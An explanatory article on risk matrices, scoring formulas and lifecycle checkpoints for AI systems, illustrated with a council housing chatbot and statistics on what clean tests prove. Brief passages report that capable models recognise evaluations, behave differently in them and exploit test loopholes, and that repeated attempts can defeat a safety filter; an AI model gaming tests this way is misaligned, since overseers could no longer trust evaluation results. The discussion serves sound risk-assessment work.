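# Risk matrices and lifecycle checkpoints for evaluating AI systems

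## What risk matrices and lifecycle checkpoints are

A risk matrix is a grid for rating possible harms. One side gives a harm's likelihood, the other gives its severity (how bad it would be if it happened), and each cell holds the rating for that combination. A lifecycle checkpoint is a point in a system's development or use at which a named person or body decides, on stated evidence, whether the system proceeds, changes, waits or stops. Armed forces and engineering firms have used both for decades. Governments and companies now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), from chatbots that explain tax rules to the large general-purpose models that a few "frontier" laboratories train at the limit of current ability.

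A risk matrix records judgements about harm in a form that people can compare, and at a lifecycle checkpoint somebody has to act on those judgements. An organisation can easily have one without the other. It may keep a careful matrix that no decision-maker reads, or hold release meetings where people approve every system on the basis of a good demonstration.

### A small matrix

Most matrices divide each axis into three to eight bands, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page on military equipment. This invented example has three.

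| | Minor harm (1) | Serious harm (2) | Severe harm (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (3) | 3, amber | 6, red | 9, red |
| Possible (2) | 2, green | 4, amber | 6, red |
| Unlikely (1) | 1, green | 2, green | 3, amber |

Suppose a benefits office wants a language model to draft letters telling people whether they qualify for a payment. One possible harm is a letter that wrongly refuses somebody, who then goes weeks without income. Staff test the model on old cases, see such errors often enough to rate the harm as likely (3), and rate its severity as serious (2). The risk score is usually likelihood times severity, here 3 × 2 = 6, and its cell in the matrix is red. Some matrices put a word or a letter in the cell instead of a number. The ratings are ordinal, which means they only give an order. A likelihood of 3 is higher than a 2, but the scale doesn't specify how much higher.

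The score of 6 is the inherent risk, the risk before any safeguard. Suppose the office then has a caseworker check every letter against the file before posting it. Few wrong refusals get past the check, so staff lower the likelihood to unlikely (1) and the score falls to 1 × 2 = 2, which is green. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. The severity rating stays the same because a claimant who is wrongly refused still loses as much as before. A fast appeal with back payment might lower the severity. The second score depends entirely on caseworkers catching errors, so it needs evidence about the caseworkers as well as the model.

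Staff enter both scores in a risk register. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a register as a record of risks, their priority, their owners and the plans for reducing them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) would add the assumptions behind each entry, how staff found the risk, and a history of changes, so that an auditor can trace how a rating came about.

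To act on a score, the office must first decide how much risk it will accept, and of what kind. This is its risk appetite, which its leaders set. They might accept clumsy wording in many letters but errors about money in very few. An acceptance criterion turns the appetite into a rule, fixed in advance, for when a risk is low enough to proceed. For example, the office might rule that no system goes live with a red residual risk and that an amber one needs the director's signature. NZTA's *Risk matrix*, a tool from New Zealand's transport agency, has a similar rule for its five-by-five grid, under which an activity that scores between 20 and 25 must not take place.

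Safety-critical industries often write their criteria as probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that require specified safeguards once a model reaches them.

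### The risk management cycle

Risk matrices and lifecycle checkpoints are parts of a longer process. In planning, an organisation decides what the system is for, whom it may affect and which acceptance criteria will apply. It then identifies risks by listing the sources of harm, the events that could follow, the existing controls and the consequences. In analysis, staff estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. In evaluation, they compare those estimates with the criteria set in planning. If a risk is too high, they change the system or add safeguards to mitigate it. They then repeat the analysis and evaluation until the risk meets the criterion or they give up. Monitoring takes place throughout the process and continues after release, when experience may contradict the estimates.

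People use the matrix at three of these steps. In planning, they define the bands and colour the cells. In analysis, they pick a row and a column for each risk, and in evaluation they read off the result. The UK Ministry of Defence classes the matrix as an evaluation technique because the estimates have to come from elsewhere: expert judgement, records of similar systems, or detailed modelling of how an accident would unfold. The matrix adds no information to these estimates, and a team can place a risk in a cell without knowing how often its model errs.

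The checkpoint follows evaluation and requires someone with the authority to decide, whereas the matrix requires only assessors. If the residual risk meets the criterion, that person can let the system go on. If it does not, they can send the system back for mitigation, hold it until better evidence arrives, or end the project. They are not obliged to proceed even if the risk meets the criterion. Ziosi and colleagues separate the criteria for accepting a risk from the criteria for choosing between options such as deployment, delay and restriction, where benefits count as well as harms. The benefits office could reasonably drop a system whose risks are all green if it saves the caseworkers no time.

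### The phases of an AI system's life

The cycle repeats as a system moves from proposal to retirement. Over that time, what assessors can know about a risk changes, and so does how disruptive it would be to stop.

At the proposal stage, someone names a task and asks whether AI suits it. No system exists yet, so the ratings are based on experience with similar ones, and the idea can be abandoned with almost no loss. In the data and design phase, a team chooses the data, the model and the points at which people will check or override the system. Ziosi and colleagues compare one measure from this phase, removing dangerous material from training data, to what safety engineers call inherently safe design. Engineers prefer such design to protections added later because guards can fail and users can ignore warnings.

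The next stage is training, in which the developer fits the model to the data and then adjusts its behaviour, often with feedback from people or other AI systems. In testing, evaluators run benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and organise red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system to find its weaknesses. Test results are an imperfect guide to how a model will behave in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them.

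A developer may then use the model internally, giving access only to its own staff. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems often go through this phase first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases. The phase is easy to leave off a diagram because no customer is involved. For release, a developer can admit a small group of users, offer the model through an online service that it controls, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Only the first two options give the developer a practical way to withdraw access.

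Once the system is in operation, its owner can check the risk ratings against usage records, complaints and accidents. An earlier assessment may no longer hold if the supplier updates the model, the office connects the system to a new database, or a different group of claimants starts to receive its letters. Because AI systems have no final version to check, the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) covers every stage from the choice of a use case to retirement. At retirement, the owner switches the system off and has to decide what happens to the stored data and to the people and services that depended on the system.

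One organisation seldom carries out all these phases. A laboratory trains, tests and releases a general-purpose model, while the benefits office begins at the proposal phase with a product already in use elsewhere, and each makes its own decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers, the businesses that host models and those that deploy them share limited information, so the office may have to rate a harm without seeing the laboratory's evidence.

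### Where the two tools came from

*MIL-STD-882A* (1977), a US Department of Defense standard for preventing accidents with military systems, included both ideas. It covered ratings of hazard severity and probability. It also covered a series of phases with milestones and reviews, from demonstration and validation through full-scale engineering development to production and deployment. The 1984 edition contained a grid of five likelihood levels by four severity levels.

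A later edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), defines the bands precisely. A catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A negligible one causes less than $100,000 in losses and no lost working days. Likelihood runs from frequent down to improbable, and the grid assigns each combination of severity and likelihood a risk level: high, serious, medium or low. A catastrophic mishap with a remote chance of happening is serious, and one with an improbable chance is medium. A further level, eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist, and the standard does not allow training, warnings or protective equipment to count as elimination. Shipping and the offshore oil and gas industry have their own grids.

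Reviews between stages are just as familiar outside the military. In product development, managers review the work so far at a "stage gate" before they pay for the next stage.

Both practices reached AI through general guidance on risk. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out a process for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on risk management for AI. Ziosi and colleagues observe that existing AI standards mainly address systems built for one task and largely predate general-purpose models.

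People also disagree about what the axes should measure. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a product safety text, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. They consider ISO 31000 too centred on the organisation for a technology that can hurt people outside it. A company that rates severity by its own objectives may record the wrongful refusal of a claim as a small risk to its reputation, whereas one that rates harm to people would count the claimant's lost income.

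The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. The accompanying playbook describes the typical approach as multiplying impact by likelihood, or combining them qualitatively, to get a risk score. It offers red, amber and green as one possible scale and suggests impact assessments at key stages of the lifecycle. Government bodies have since turned such advice into forms and procedures. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* gives Australian officials a matrix to fill in. The CDDO's *Reference Operating Model*, written for the British public sector, uses a project's risk tier to set how much control it receives. The project then passes through four phases, with gates between them and a log of the decisions.

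Frontier developers use matrices less. Bengio and colleagues list the matrix among many methods for analysing and evaluating risk, and report that some developers have basic ones in their published safety frameworks, though they cite only NVIDIA's. In their comparison of frameworks, Cohere grades harm by likelihood and severity, from low to very high, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon organise their frameworks around what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to express a risk as a score, matrix or probability distribution, or in another adequate format.

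### Discussing, ranking and authorising

People bring out a matrix for three different purposes, and a grid that is good enough for one may be quite unfit for another.

The least demanding use of a risk matrix is to get people talking. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it an advantage that non-specialists easily understand the matrix. In the benefits office, a lawyer might rate a wrong refusal as severe and an engineer might rate it as minor, until they discover that the lawyer was thinking of a claimant with no savings and the engineer of one whose payment arrives a week late. The final number hardly matters for this purpose. The meeting succeeds if it brings out a harm nobody had listed or a disagreement nobody had noticed.

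Ranking is a more demanding use, because staff will spend time and money in the order that the scores suggest. The Ministry recommends a coarse ranking early in a project, so that the most significant problems get attention first. The order has to be roughly right, but it doesn't matter if all the scores are too high or too low together. The Ministry considers matrices good for this, as long as the issues being compared affect the same system or activity.

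The hardest use of the grid is to authorise a decision. Under the American military standard, the appropriate authority must accept a known risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it, and the grid determines who that authority is. According to the policy quoted in a briefing from NDIA, an American defence industry association, the service's acquisition executive accepts high risks, the executive officer level below accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones. A user representative must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. If accident reports later show that a risk is greater than people thought, someone must accept it again.

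A shift of one band can therefore move a decision to a more junior manager. The level itself has to be right, so it no longer helps if the errors all run in the same direction. The Ministry is most cautious on this point. It regards matrices as ineffective for understanding absolute risk, and it warns that they treat issues one at a time, so they don't show the total risk. Ten amber risks in one system may together amount to more than a single red one, but the matrix won't show this. The Ministry advises against using a matrix to check whether a system meets a numerical safety target, or as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. Its own guidance uses the matrix more narrowly, to choose which level of management reviews each issue. The manager still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and may need different evidence to do so. Bengio and colleagues found no established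 mechanism for validating such judgements when developers of general-purpose AI make them before a release.

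## How an AI risk matrix is built and scored

The UK Government published its AI Risk Management Toolkit on 8 September 2026 for anyone who designs, buys or runs an AI product. The toolkit is meant as a starting point, and teams can adapt its scales. It comes with a spreadsheet workbook that calculates a score for each risk from two ratings the team enters.

That score depends on several decisions. For example, a council's chatbot might give 10,000 answers a day about housing support. Most of its mistakes, such as giving an old phone number, would do little damage. But a serious mistake, such as wrongly telling a family that they don't qualify or giving them the wrong deadline, could cost them their claim.

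### Describing the risk

The council puts together a team of technical staff, lawyers, housing specialists and people who will use the system. They look for risks in nine categories:

- financial: running costs, repairs and the cost of automated decisions
- legal and regulatory compliance: breaches of data protection, equality or other law
- transparency and explainability: whether people know they are dealing with AI and can understand its output
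- fairness: bias or discrimination against particular groups
- accountability and governance: whether somebody is clearly responsible for the system
- contestability and redress: whether people can challenge an output and have a mistake put right
- technical robustness: whether the system works reliably, even with unexpected data
- security: attacks, leaks and poisoned data
- people and the environment: physical and mental well-being, critical infrastructure and the natural environment

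The categories overlap. A wrong answer about housing is a failure of technical robustness, but it also belongs under redress if the affected family cannot get their claim reopened, and under fairness if most of the errors affect people who write in poor English. The toolkit has no rule for deciding whether to enter such a failure once or under all three categories.

Whichever category they use, the team needs an event specific enough to rate. They define it as at least one household losing its claim in a given day because it relied on a wrong answer.

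### Rating likelihood and severity

The toolkit has five likelihood bands. A risk is rare (1) if its probability is under 5%, unlikely (2) from 5% to 20%, possible (3) from 20% to 50%, likely (4) from 50% to 80%, and almost certain (5) above 80%. The toolkit doesn't specify a time period for these percentages, so the council had to choose one. A period longer than a day would give a higher rating.

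Suppose trials suggest that one answer in 10,000 causes a household to lose its claim. If the errors are independent, the chance that a day's 10,000 answers cause no lost claims is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 63%, which rates as likely (4).

Severity, which the toolkit calls impact, also runs from 1 to 5. These are its main numerical bands:

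| Severity | Downtime or delay | Financial loss to the organisation | Cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | under 1 hour | under £10,000 | under £1,000 |
| 2, minor | 1 to 4 hours | £10,000 to £50,000 | £1,000 to £5,000 |
| 3, moderate | 4 to 8 hours | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5,000 to £20,000 |
| 4, major | 8 to 24 hours | £200,000 to £1 million | £20,000 to £100,000 |
| 5, catastrophic | over 24 hours | over £1 million | over £100,000 |

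The toolkit also has bands for staff turnover, absence, training costs and complaints. For morale, public trust, fairness and reputation, it has only graded phrases, from "no change" through "noticeable decrease" to "severe decrease".

Every limit in the column for citizens is a tenth of the limit for the organisation, so a loss of £30,000 is minor if the council bears it and major if residents do. This partly answers the objection that organisations rate harm by their own objectives. But it is unclear whether the limits for citizens apply to one household's loss or to the total for everyone affected. If each lost claim is worth £600 a month for a year, one household's loss of £7,200 is rated moderate, while the combined loss of fourteen such households, £100,800, is rated catastrophic.

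The bands for delay suit a website failure better than a claim for support. The UK Government describes delay in access to a service as extra days of processing caused by AI errors, but the top band starts at 24 hours. If the family has to apply again and waits three weeks, the delay is rated catastrophic, while the loss of a year's support is rated only moderate.

No row covers injury or death, although one of the nine categories is people and the environment. The American military standard, by contrast, includes death in its definition of a catastrophic mishap. Where the toolkit has no measurable band, the team has to agree on a sensible rating with experts and the people concerned. They would presumably give a death the top rating, which is also the rating for a website that is down for 25 hours. This gap matters for the chatbot if a family loses its home and somebody falls ill as a result.

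### When one risk has several outcomes

The lost claim now has three severity ratings: 3 for the household's money, 5 for the delay, and 1 for the council's finances if the council loses less than £10,000. Under the toolkit, the team can use either the highest rating or a weighted combination of all three, but the toolkit includes no suggested weights.

With five bands on each axis, multiplying the two ratings gives a risk score from 1 to 25, though this can put risks in the wrong order. The council's score is 4 × 5 = 20 if it uses the highest rating among the three outcomes, or 4 × 3 = 12 if it uses their equally weighted average.

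The average severity falls when the team lists more minor outcomes. If somebody adds media coverage and rates it negligible, the average drops to 2.5 and the score to 10, although the family is no better off. Taking the highest rating avoids this but hides any improvement in the other outcomes. If the council searched its records for wrong answers, reopened the affected claims and backdated the payments, the family would get its money, but the severity would still be 5 because of the delay. The highest rating seems the safer default for a risk to people's homes, and the rest of this example uses it.

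### Comparing the score with an appetite

Before planning any treatment, the team compares the risk with the organisation's risk appetite. The toolkit defines five levels of appetite (averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager) separately for each category. On redress, for example, a cautious department accepts only projects where people are unlikely to contest an AI decision and where it has taken steps to make this less likely. An open department accepts that people may contest AI decisions, provided it has taken similar steps.

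None of the risk appetite definitions includes a score, so a department with a cautious appetite cannot look up whether a risk score of 12 is acceptable. Two departments with the same stated appetite could reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot. The UK Government warns that teams will have problems without "clearly defined and measurable levels of risk appetite", and calls defining them the hardest part of any such toolkit. It expects departments to replace its examples with their own.

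The council therefore has to write its own acceptance criterion. Suppose it decides that a system with any score of 15 or more cannot go live, and that one with a score from 8 to 14 needs the housing director's approval. The chatbot has a score of 20, so it could not go live.

Other government guidance attaches numbers to risk appetite, though not to the risk score. One example is the UK government's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale*, the reference operating model whose project phases and gates were described earlier. Version 1.0 is a reference release from May 2026, though the UK government's *AI Technology Enablement* page that links to it is marked as an alpha version and not official. The model's central position on fairness is "minimal", and for a system like the chatbot, which gives citizens advice with real consequences, accuracy may differ by no more than five percentage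 points between protected groups. Its position on redress is "cautious", and a service must pause if it misses its own redress deadlines in more than 5% of cases.

These rules are much easier to check than the phrases in the toolkit, but they don't measure how serious an error is. Under the same model, the chatbot must answer at least 92% of test questions correctly. At exactly that accuracy in use, it would give 800 wrong answers a day and still meet the requirement. The rule treats an old phone number the same as a lost claim, although a severity rating is supposed to distinguish between them.

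Frontier AI developers are also vague about how much risk they would tolerate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' published safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

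### Treating the risk and scoring it again

The toolkit groups risk treatments into four kinds. The council can avoid the risk by not letting the chatbot discuss eligibility or deadlines, or limit it with safeguards. It can also transfer some of the risk to another party, for instance through a supplier warranty, or accept the risk as it stands if it falls within the council's risk appetite.

Transfer is supposed to move a risk to whoever can manage it best. It needs particular care in a public service. One of the toolkit's suggestions for transfer is to tell users that they rely on the system at their own risk and must check its output. That may be reasonable when the user is a trained official who has the rules available. In the chatbot's case, it would pass the risk to the family that asked for help, who would have difficulty spotting a mistake.

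The council chooses to limit the risk by adding a program that compares every answer about eligibility or deadlines with the published rules and sends any mismatch to a housing officer. If this stops nine in ten of the seriously wrong answers, one answer in 100,000 will cause a household to lose its claim, and the chance of at least one such loss in a day will fall from 63% to about 9.5%. The likelihood rating will then fall from 4 to 2.

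| | Likelihood | Severity | Score with highest severity | Score with average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 4 | 5 | 20 | 12 |
| After the safeguard | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

The residual risk scores 10, so it needs the director's approval. If the team had used average severity, the risk would have scored 6 and needed no approval, so the method of combining outcomes determines whether the director sees it.

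The result also depends on whether the matrix multiplies likelihood by severity. The Digital Transformation Agency's matrix for Australian officials rates each cell low, medium or high instead of giving it a number. If its top severity band, "severe", corresponds to "catastrophic" in the British toolkit, the lost claim is rated high both before and after the safeguard, so officials would see no change in a risk that had fallen by nine tenths. But the Australian matrix treats severe harms more strictly. It rates an unlikely, severe harm high and an almost certain, minor harm medium, while the British toolkit scores both 10.

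### Weighting the categories

The toolkit also lets a team weight whole categories by importance. For example, a team with an internal system might weight financial risks less and transparency more. These weights are separate from the weights for the outcomes of a single risk, and the toolkit includes no suggested values for either.

Suppose the council's register has a second entry, a 20% to 50% chance that the supplier's charges will exceed the budget by several hundred thousand pounds. This risk scores 3 × 4 = 12, so it ranks above the lost claims, which score 10. If the council then decides that redress matters more than money and multiplies every redress score by 1.5, the lost claims rise to 15 and move to the top of the list.

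For ranking, weighting the scores is a sensible way to record a priority that the two ratings leave out. It causes trouble when the council applies its acceptance criterion, which bars any system with a score of 15 from going live. The families face the same risk as before, but the weighting has moved the system from needing a signature to being unacceptable. It has also raised the maximum redress score to 37.5, while the council set its limits for a scale that stopped at 25. The council could use weighted scores for ranking and unweighted scores for approval, but the toolkit doesn't specify which to compare with the risk appetite.

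Because of the weights, a risk's score also depends on its category. If the team had entered the lost claim under technical robustness, which has no extra weight, its score would have stayed at 10. Somebody who wanted the system to go live could choose that category to get the lower score without changing either rating.

### Adding a third factor

Likelihood and severity don't account for how soon anyone would notice the harm. A family that receives a wrong answer may never learn it was wrong, and so never complain. That mistake could then affect many more families than a mistake that sets off an alarm.

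The chip maker NVIDIA includes this in its scores. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the company's formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 to 4. Each of the other four factors is scored 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher scores for worse cases. For duration, a permanent harm scores 2 and a transient one 0.5. For detectability, a hidden fault scores 2 and an easily detected one 0.5. The total ranges from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

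The chatbot's lost claims might get 3 for frequency, 2 for duration because the loss is permanent, 1 for a rapid onset, 1 because they are hard to detect and 2 because they occur at random. The score is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. After the safeguard, frequency falls to 2, but most of the apparent benefit depends on how the team rates detection. The team could argue that the new checking program makes errors easy to detect, which gives 2 × 3 × 2.5 = 15. It would be at least as reasonable to call the remaining errors hidden faults, because the ones that still reach families are those the program missed. That gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

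The middle term, which NVIDIA calls severity, covers only how long the harm lasts and how fast it begins. The formula leaves out the size of the harm, which is a serious omission in a score for deciding what to fix first. An error that costs a resident £5 gets the same score as one that makes a family lose its home, if the two are equally frequent, lasting, sudden, hidden and unpredictable. Duration and detectability also overlap, because a fault that nobody notices usually lasts longer.

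The published template shows a disinformation risk falling from 49 to 5 after the developer blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of use and adds a watermark. No combination of the permitted ratings produces 49; the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The figure may be only a placeholder, but a reader cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Simkin and colleagues put little trust in the exact score for a single risk and consider comparisons between models and types of risk far more useful.

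Another approach keeps two axes and includes detectability in one of them. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, rate a system's influence on a decision against the consequences of a wrong decision. Consequence covers severity, probability and the chance of catching an error before it does harm. Influence is a useful addition, since a wrong answer matters more when the family has no other source of advice. But assessors have to combine three different quantities into a single rating of low, medium or high, with no rule for doing so.

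The cell then determines how closely people must supervise the system. If the council rated both influence and consequence as high, a person would have to keep authority over the decisions, and the AI could only support them. If the council took this to mean that an officer must check every answer, checking 10,000 answers a day at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, so the council would more likely give up the chatbot or narrow what it can discuss.

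### Composite scores

Some designers want to include far more than three factors. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 kinds of vulnerability and devised a single score between 0 and 1 for each. They start with likelihood times severity, divide it by its maximum of 25 to get x, and put the result through a curve:

U = 1 − e^(−3x)

They then combine U with five modifiers, each between 0 and 1:

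Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C stands for the social sensitivity of the setting, G for the regulation and governance that apply, T for technical exposure, E for exposure to the public and R for the weakness of the safeguards. Considering these factors is reasonable, because the same fault can do more harm in a hospital than in a writing tool. Each organisation may change the default weights and the default steepness of the curve.

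For a general-purpose chatbot, the default modifiers together add 0.4375 to every risk. A vulnerability with a likelihood of zero scores 0.438, and the worst possible one scores 0.770. No risk in such a system can reach the critical band, which starts at 0.85, or fall into the minimal band, below 0.30. Since every risk gets the same addition, the modifiers bring the scores closer together without changing the order of the risks within one system.

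If the council puts its own ratings into the formula, its safeguard halves the product from 20 to 10 but lowers the CORTEX score only from 0.756 to 0.682. This still moves the risk from high to moderate. The team could also lower R because the safeguard is in place, but that would count the safeguard twice.

Two features of the design conflict with its stated purpose. Muhammad and colleagues intend the curve to make the worst combinations stand out, but it flattens towards the top. Raising the product from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. The governance modifier is also higher for organisations with audited, well-documented management than for those with little oversight, so better governance can raise the risk score.

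The likelihoods are given to three decimal places, which overstates their precision. They are based on how often each kind of failure appears in an incident database, and Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incidents are underreported in such databases and that the severity ratings rely heavily on expert judgement. Two vulnerabilities have a likelihood of zero even though the database contains two incidents of one and three of the other.

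To show uncertainty, they recalculate ten of the scores 1,000 times with slightly different inputs. The results vary little, with standard deviations between 0.011 and 0.015, but they changed likelihood and severity by at most 10% from the original ratings and the modifiers by only slightly more. A team unsure whether the chatbot's likelihood is 2 or 4 faces a much wider range than the simulation covers.

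## Estimating likelihood for a system with no track record

The council rated the lost claim as likely because its trials suggested it would happen once in every 10,000 answers. That frequency is much harder to estimate than severity. A housing officer can use the benefit rates to work out what a lost claim costs a family before the chatbot has answered any questions. But to know how often claims will be lost, the council needs a record of this chatbot answering these residents under the current rules, and no such record exists before release.

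Engineers can often estimate how likely a new system is to fail from the records of its parts. For example, they can estimate how often a power network will fail from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that modern AI models cannot be broken down into parts in this way. Their behaviour can also change with each update, so last year's error rate may not apply to the current version.

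Deliberate misuse is even harder to predict, because people learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects phishing messages, which criminals send to trick people into handing over passwords or money. An analyst who treats each attack as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach, since attackers use their first 100 failures to design the next attempt.

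### How much use, and over what period

Even an exact error rate does not settle the rating. With its checking program in place, the chatbot causes a lost claim in one answer in 100,000. The chance that a month's 300,000 answers cause none is 0.99999 to the power of 300,000, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one is about 95%. Here is the same risk over several periods, using the likelihood bands in the UK Government's toolkit and a severity of 5:

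| Period | Answers | Chance of at least one lost claim | Likelihood | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 0.001% | 1, rare | 5 |
| One day | 10,000 | 9.5% | 2, unlikely | 10 |
| Three days | 30,000 | 26% | 3, possible | 15 |
| One week | 70,000 | 50.3% | 4, likely | 20 |
| Thirty days | 300,000 | 95% | 5, almost certain | 25 |

The chatbot is equally dangerous in every row. But the council bars any system that scores 15 or more, so the chatbot can go live with the director's approval if the team estimates likelihood per day, but not if it estimates it per week. Anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the period, so the council has to set the period and the expected amount of use before anyone rates a risk, and use the same ones for the whole register.

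Over a long period, such as a year, almost any error in a busy service becomes nearly certain, so the rating stays at 5 even if the number of errors doubles. The expected number of lost claims (about three a month, or 37 a year) is more useful because it keeps rising with use. Probability bands work better for events that will happen once or not at all, such as the supplier going bankrupt.

Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to state a time frame, such as one year or five, and to estimate the chance of harm within it. Their likelihood scale has nine levels, most of them covering a tenfold range. But some of the scale's examples give the chance per event, such as a baseball player hitting a home run in a single turn at bat, while others give the chance per year, such as a person being struck by lightning. The difference matters because the chatbot's lost claim falls near the middle of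 the scale per answer and at the top per year. Some examples are also at the wrong level. Throwing a double six three times in a row illustrates the level between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but its chance is 1 in 46,656, which is two levels lower.

### What clean tests prove

Suppose the council puts 3,000 questions to the chatbot and finds no serious error. This is good news, but it doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the chance of a serious error is p for each answer and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

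(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000, or ten serious errors a day for a system that gives 10,000 answers a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests alone cannot show that.

To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the council would need 300,000 clean tests, which is as many answers as the chatbot gives users in a month. At two minutes each, checking them would take 10,000 hours. A single failure also raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so one serious error in 3,000 tests is compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 630. Supporting the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour this way would take three billion failure-free hours. Aircraft makers instead rely heavily on what they know about parts and backups, a kind of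 evidence AI developers mostly lack.

The calculation assumes that each test is drawn independently and at random from the questions residents will ask. If staff write 300 questions in ten wordings each, they have 3,000 tests, but the chatbot may get all ten versions of a question right for the same reason. In the worst case these count as only 300 tests, and the limit is 1 in 100.

The test questions may also differ from the ones residents ask. Staff who work from the policy manual will write clear questions about ordinary cases, while residents will ask, perhaps in a second language, about a partner who moved out halfway through the month. If 5% of real questions are of kinds missing from the test set, the chatbot will answer 500 of them a day, and the 3,000 clean tests give no upper limit for its error rate on them. A serious error rate of 2% on those questions would add another ten serious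 errors a day. More tests of the original kind would lower the calculated limit but reveal none of these errors.

The most capable models may behave differently in tests than in use because they can recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues add that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. A clean result could therefore mean that the model behaves safely or that it recognised or gamed the test, and repeating the test doesn't show which.

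The 3/n limit does not hold for attackers who adapt, because their attempts are not independent. Even attackers who don't learn can defeat a weak safeguard by trying repeatedly. Wisakanto and colleagues imagine testers who get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. At that rate, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A useful estimate of misuse therefore needs the number of attempts each person can make, as well as the success rate.

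### Incident records and evaluation scores

Instead of testing a system, evaluators can look at reports of harm from other AI systems, which are gathered in public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD AI Incidents Monitor. Ziosi and colleagues note that these collections are voluntary and hard to combine. To estimate a rate, evaluators also need to know how often the systems were used. Ten reports of bad housing advice might come from 10,000 conversations or from 100 million, and developers have published only limited figures on how people use their models.

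Incident records are better at showing that a harm can happen, and how, than at showing how often it happens. For example, Bengio and colleagues consider fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

Evaluation scores are easier to get, since developers can run a benchmark whenever they like. Touzet and colleagues regard these scores as inputs to an estimate of risk, but many published assessments wrongly use them as the estimate itself. A high score on hacking tasks shows that a model could help a criminal, but not how many criminals will use it, whom they will attack or how well the victims will defend themselves.

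*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by SaferAI, tried to bridge that gap with nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers looked at about two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Most of the others were unrealistic multiple-choice tests or relied on a language model for marking. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, so the researchers had to infer it from technical tasks for the phishing model, which seems a weak basis for modelling an attack that depends on deception.

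### Asking experts

No formula converts a benchmark score into a number of successful attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method behind the nine models, instead uses expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements that is also used in the nuclear industry. Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss their reasons and estimate again. For each quantity, they give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for the range as well as the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

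Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study modeled a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals steal its data, lock its files and demand payment. The model had ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Each expert had to estimate every factor for five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

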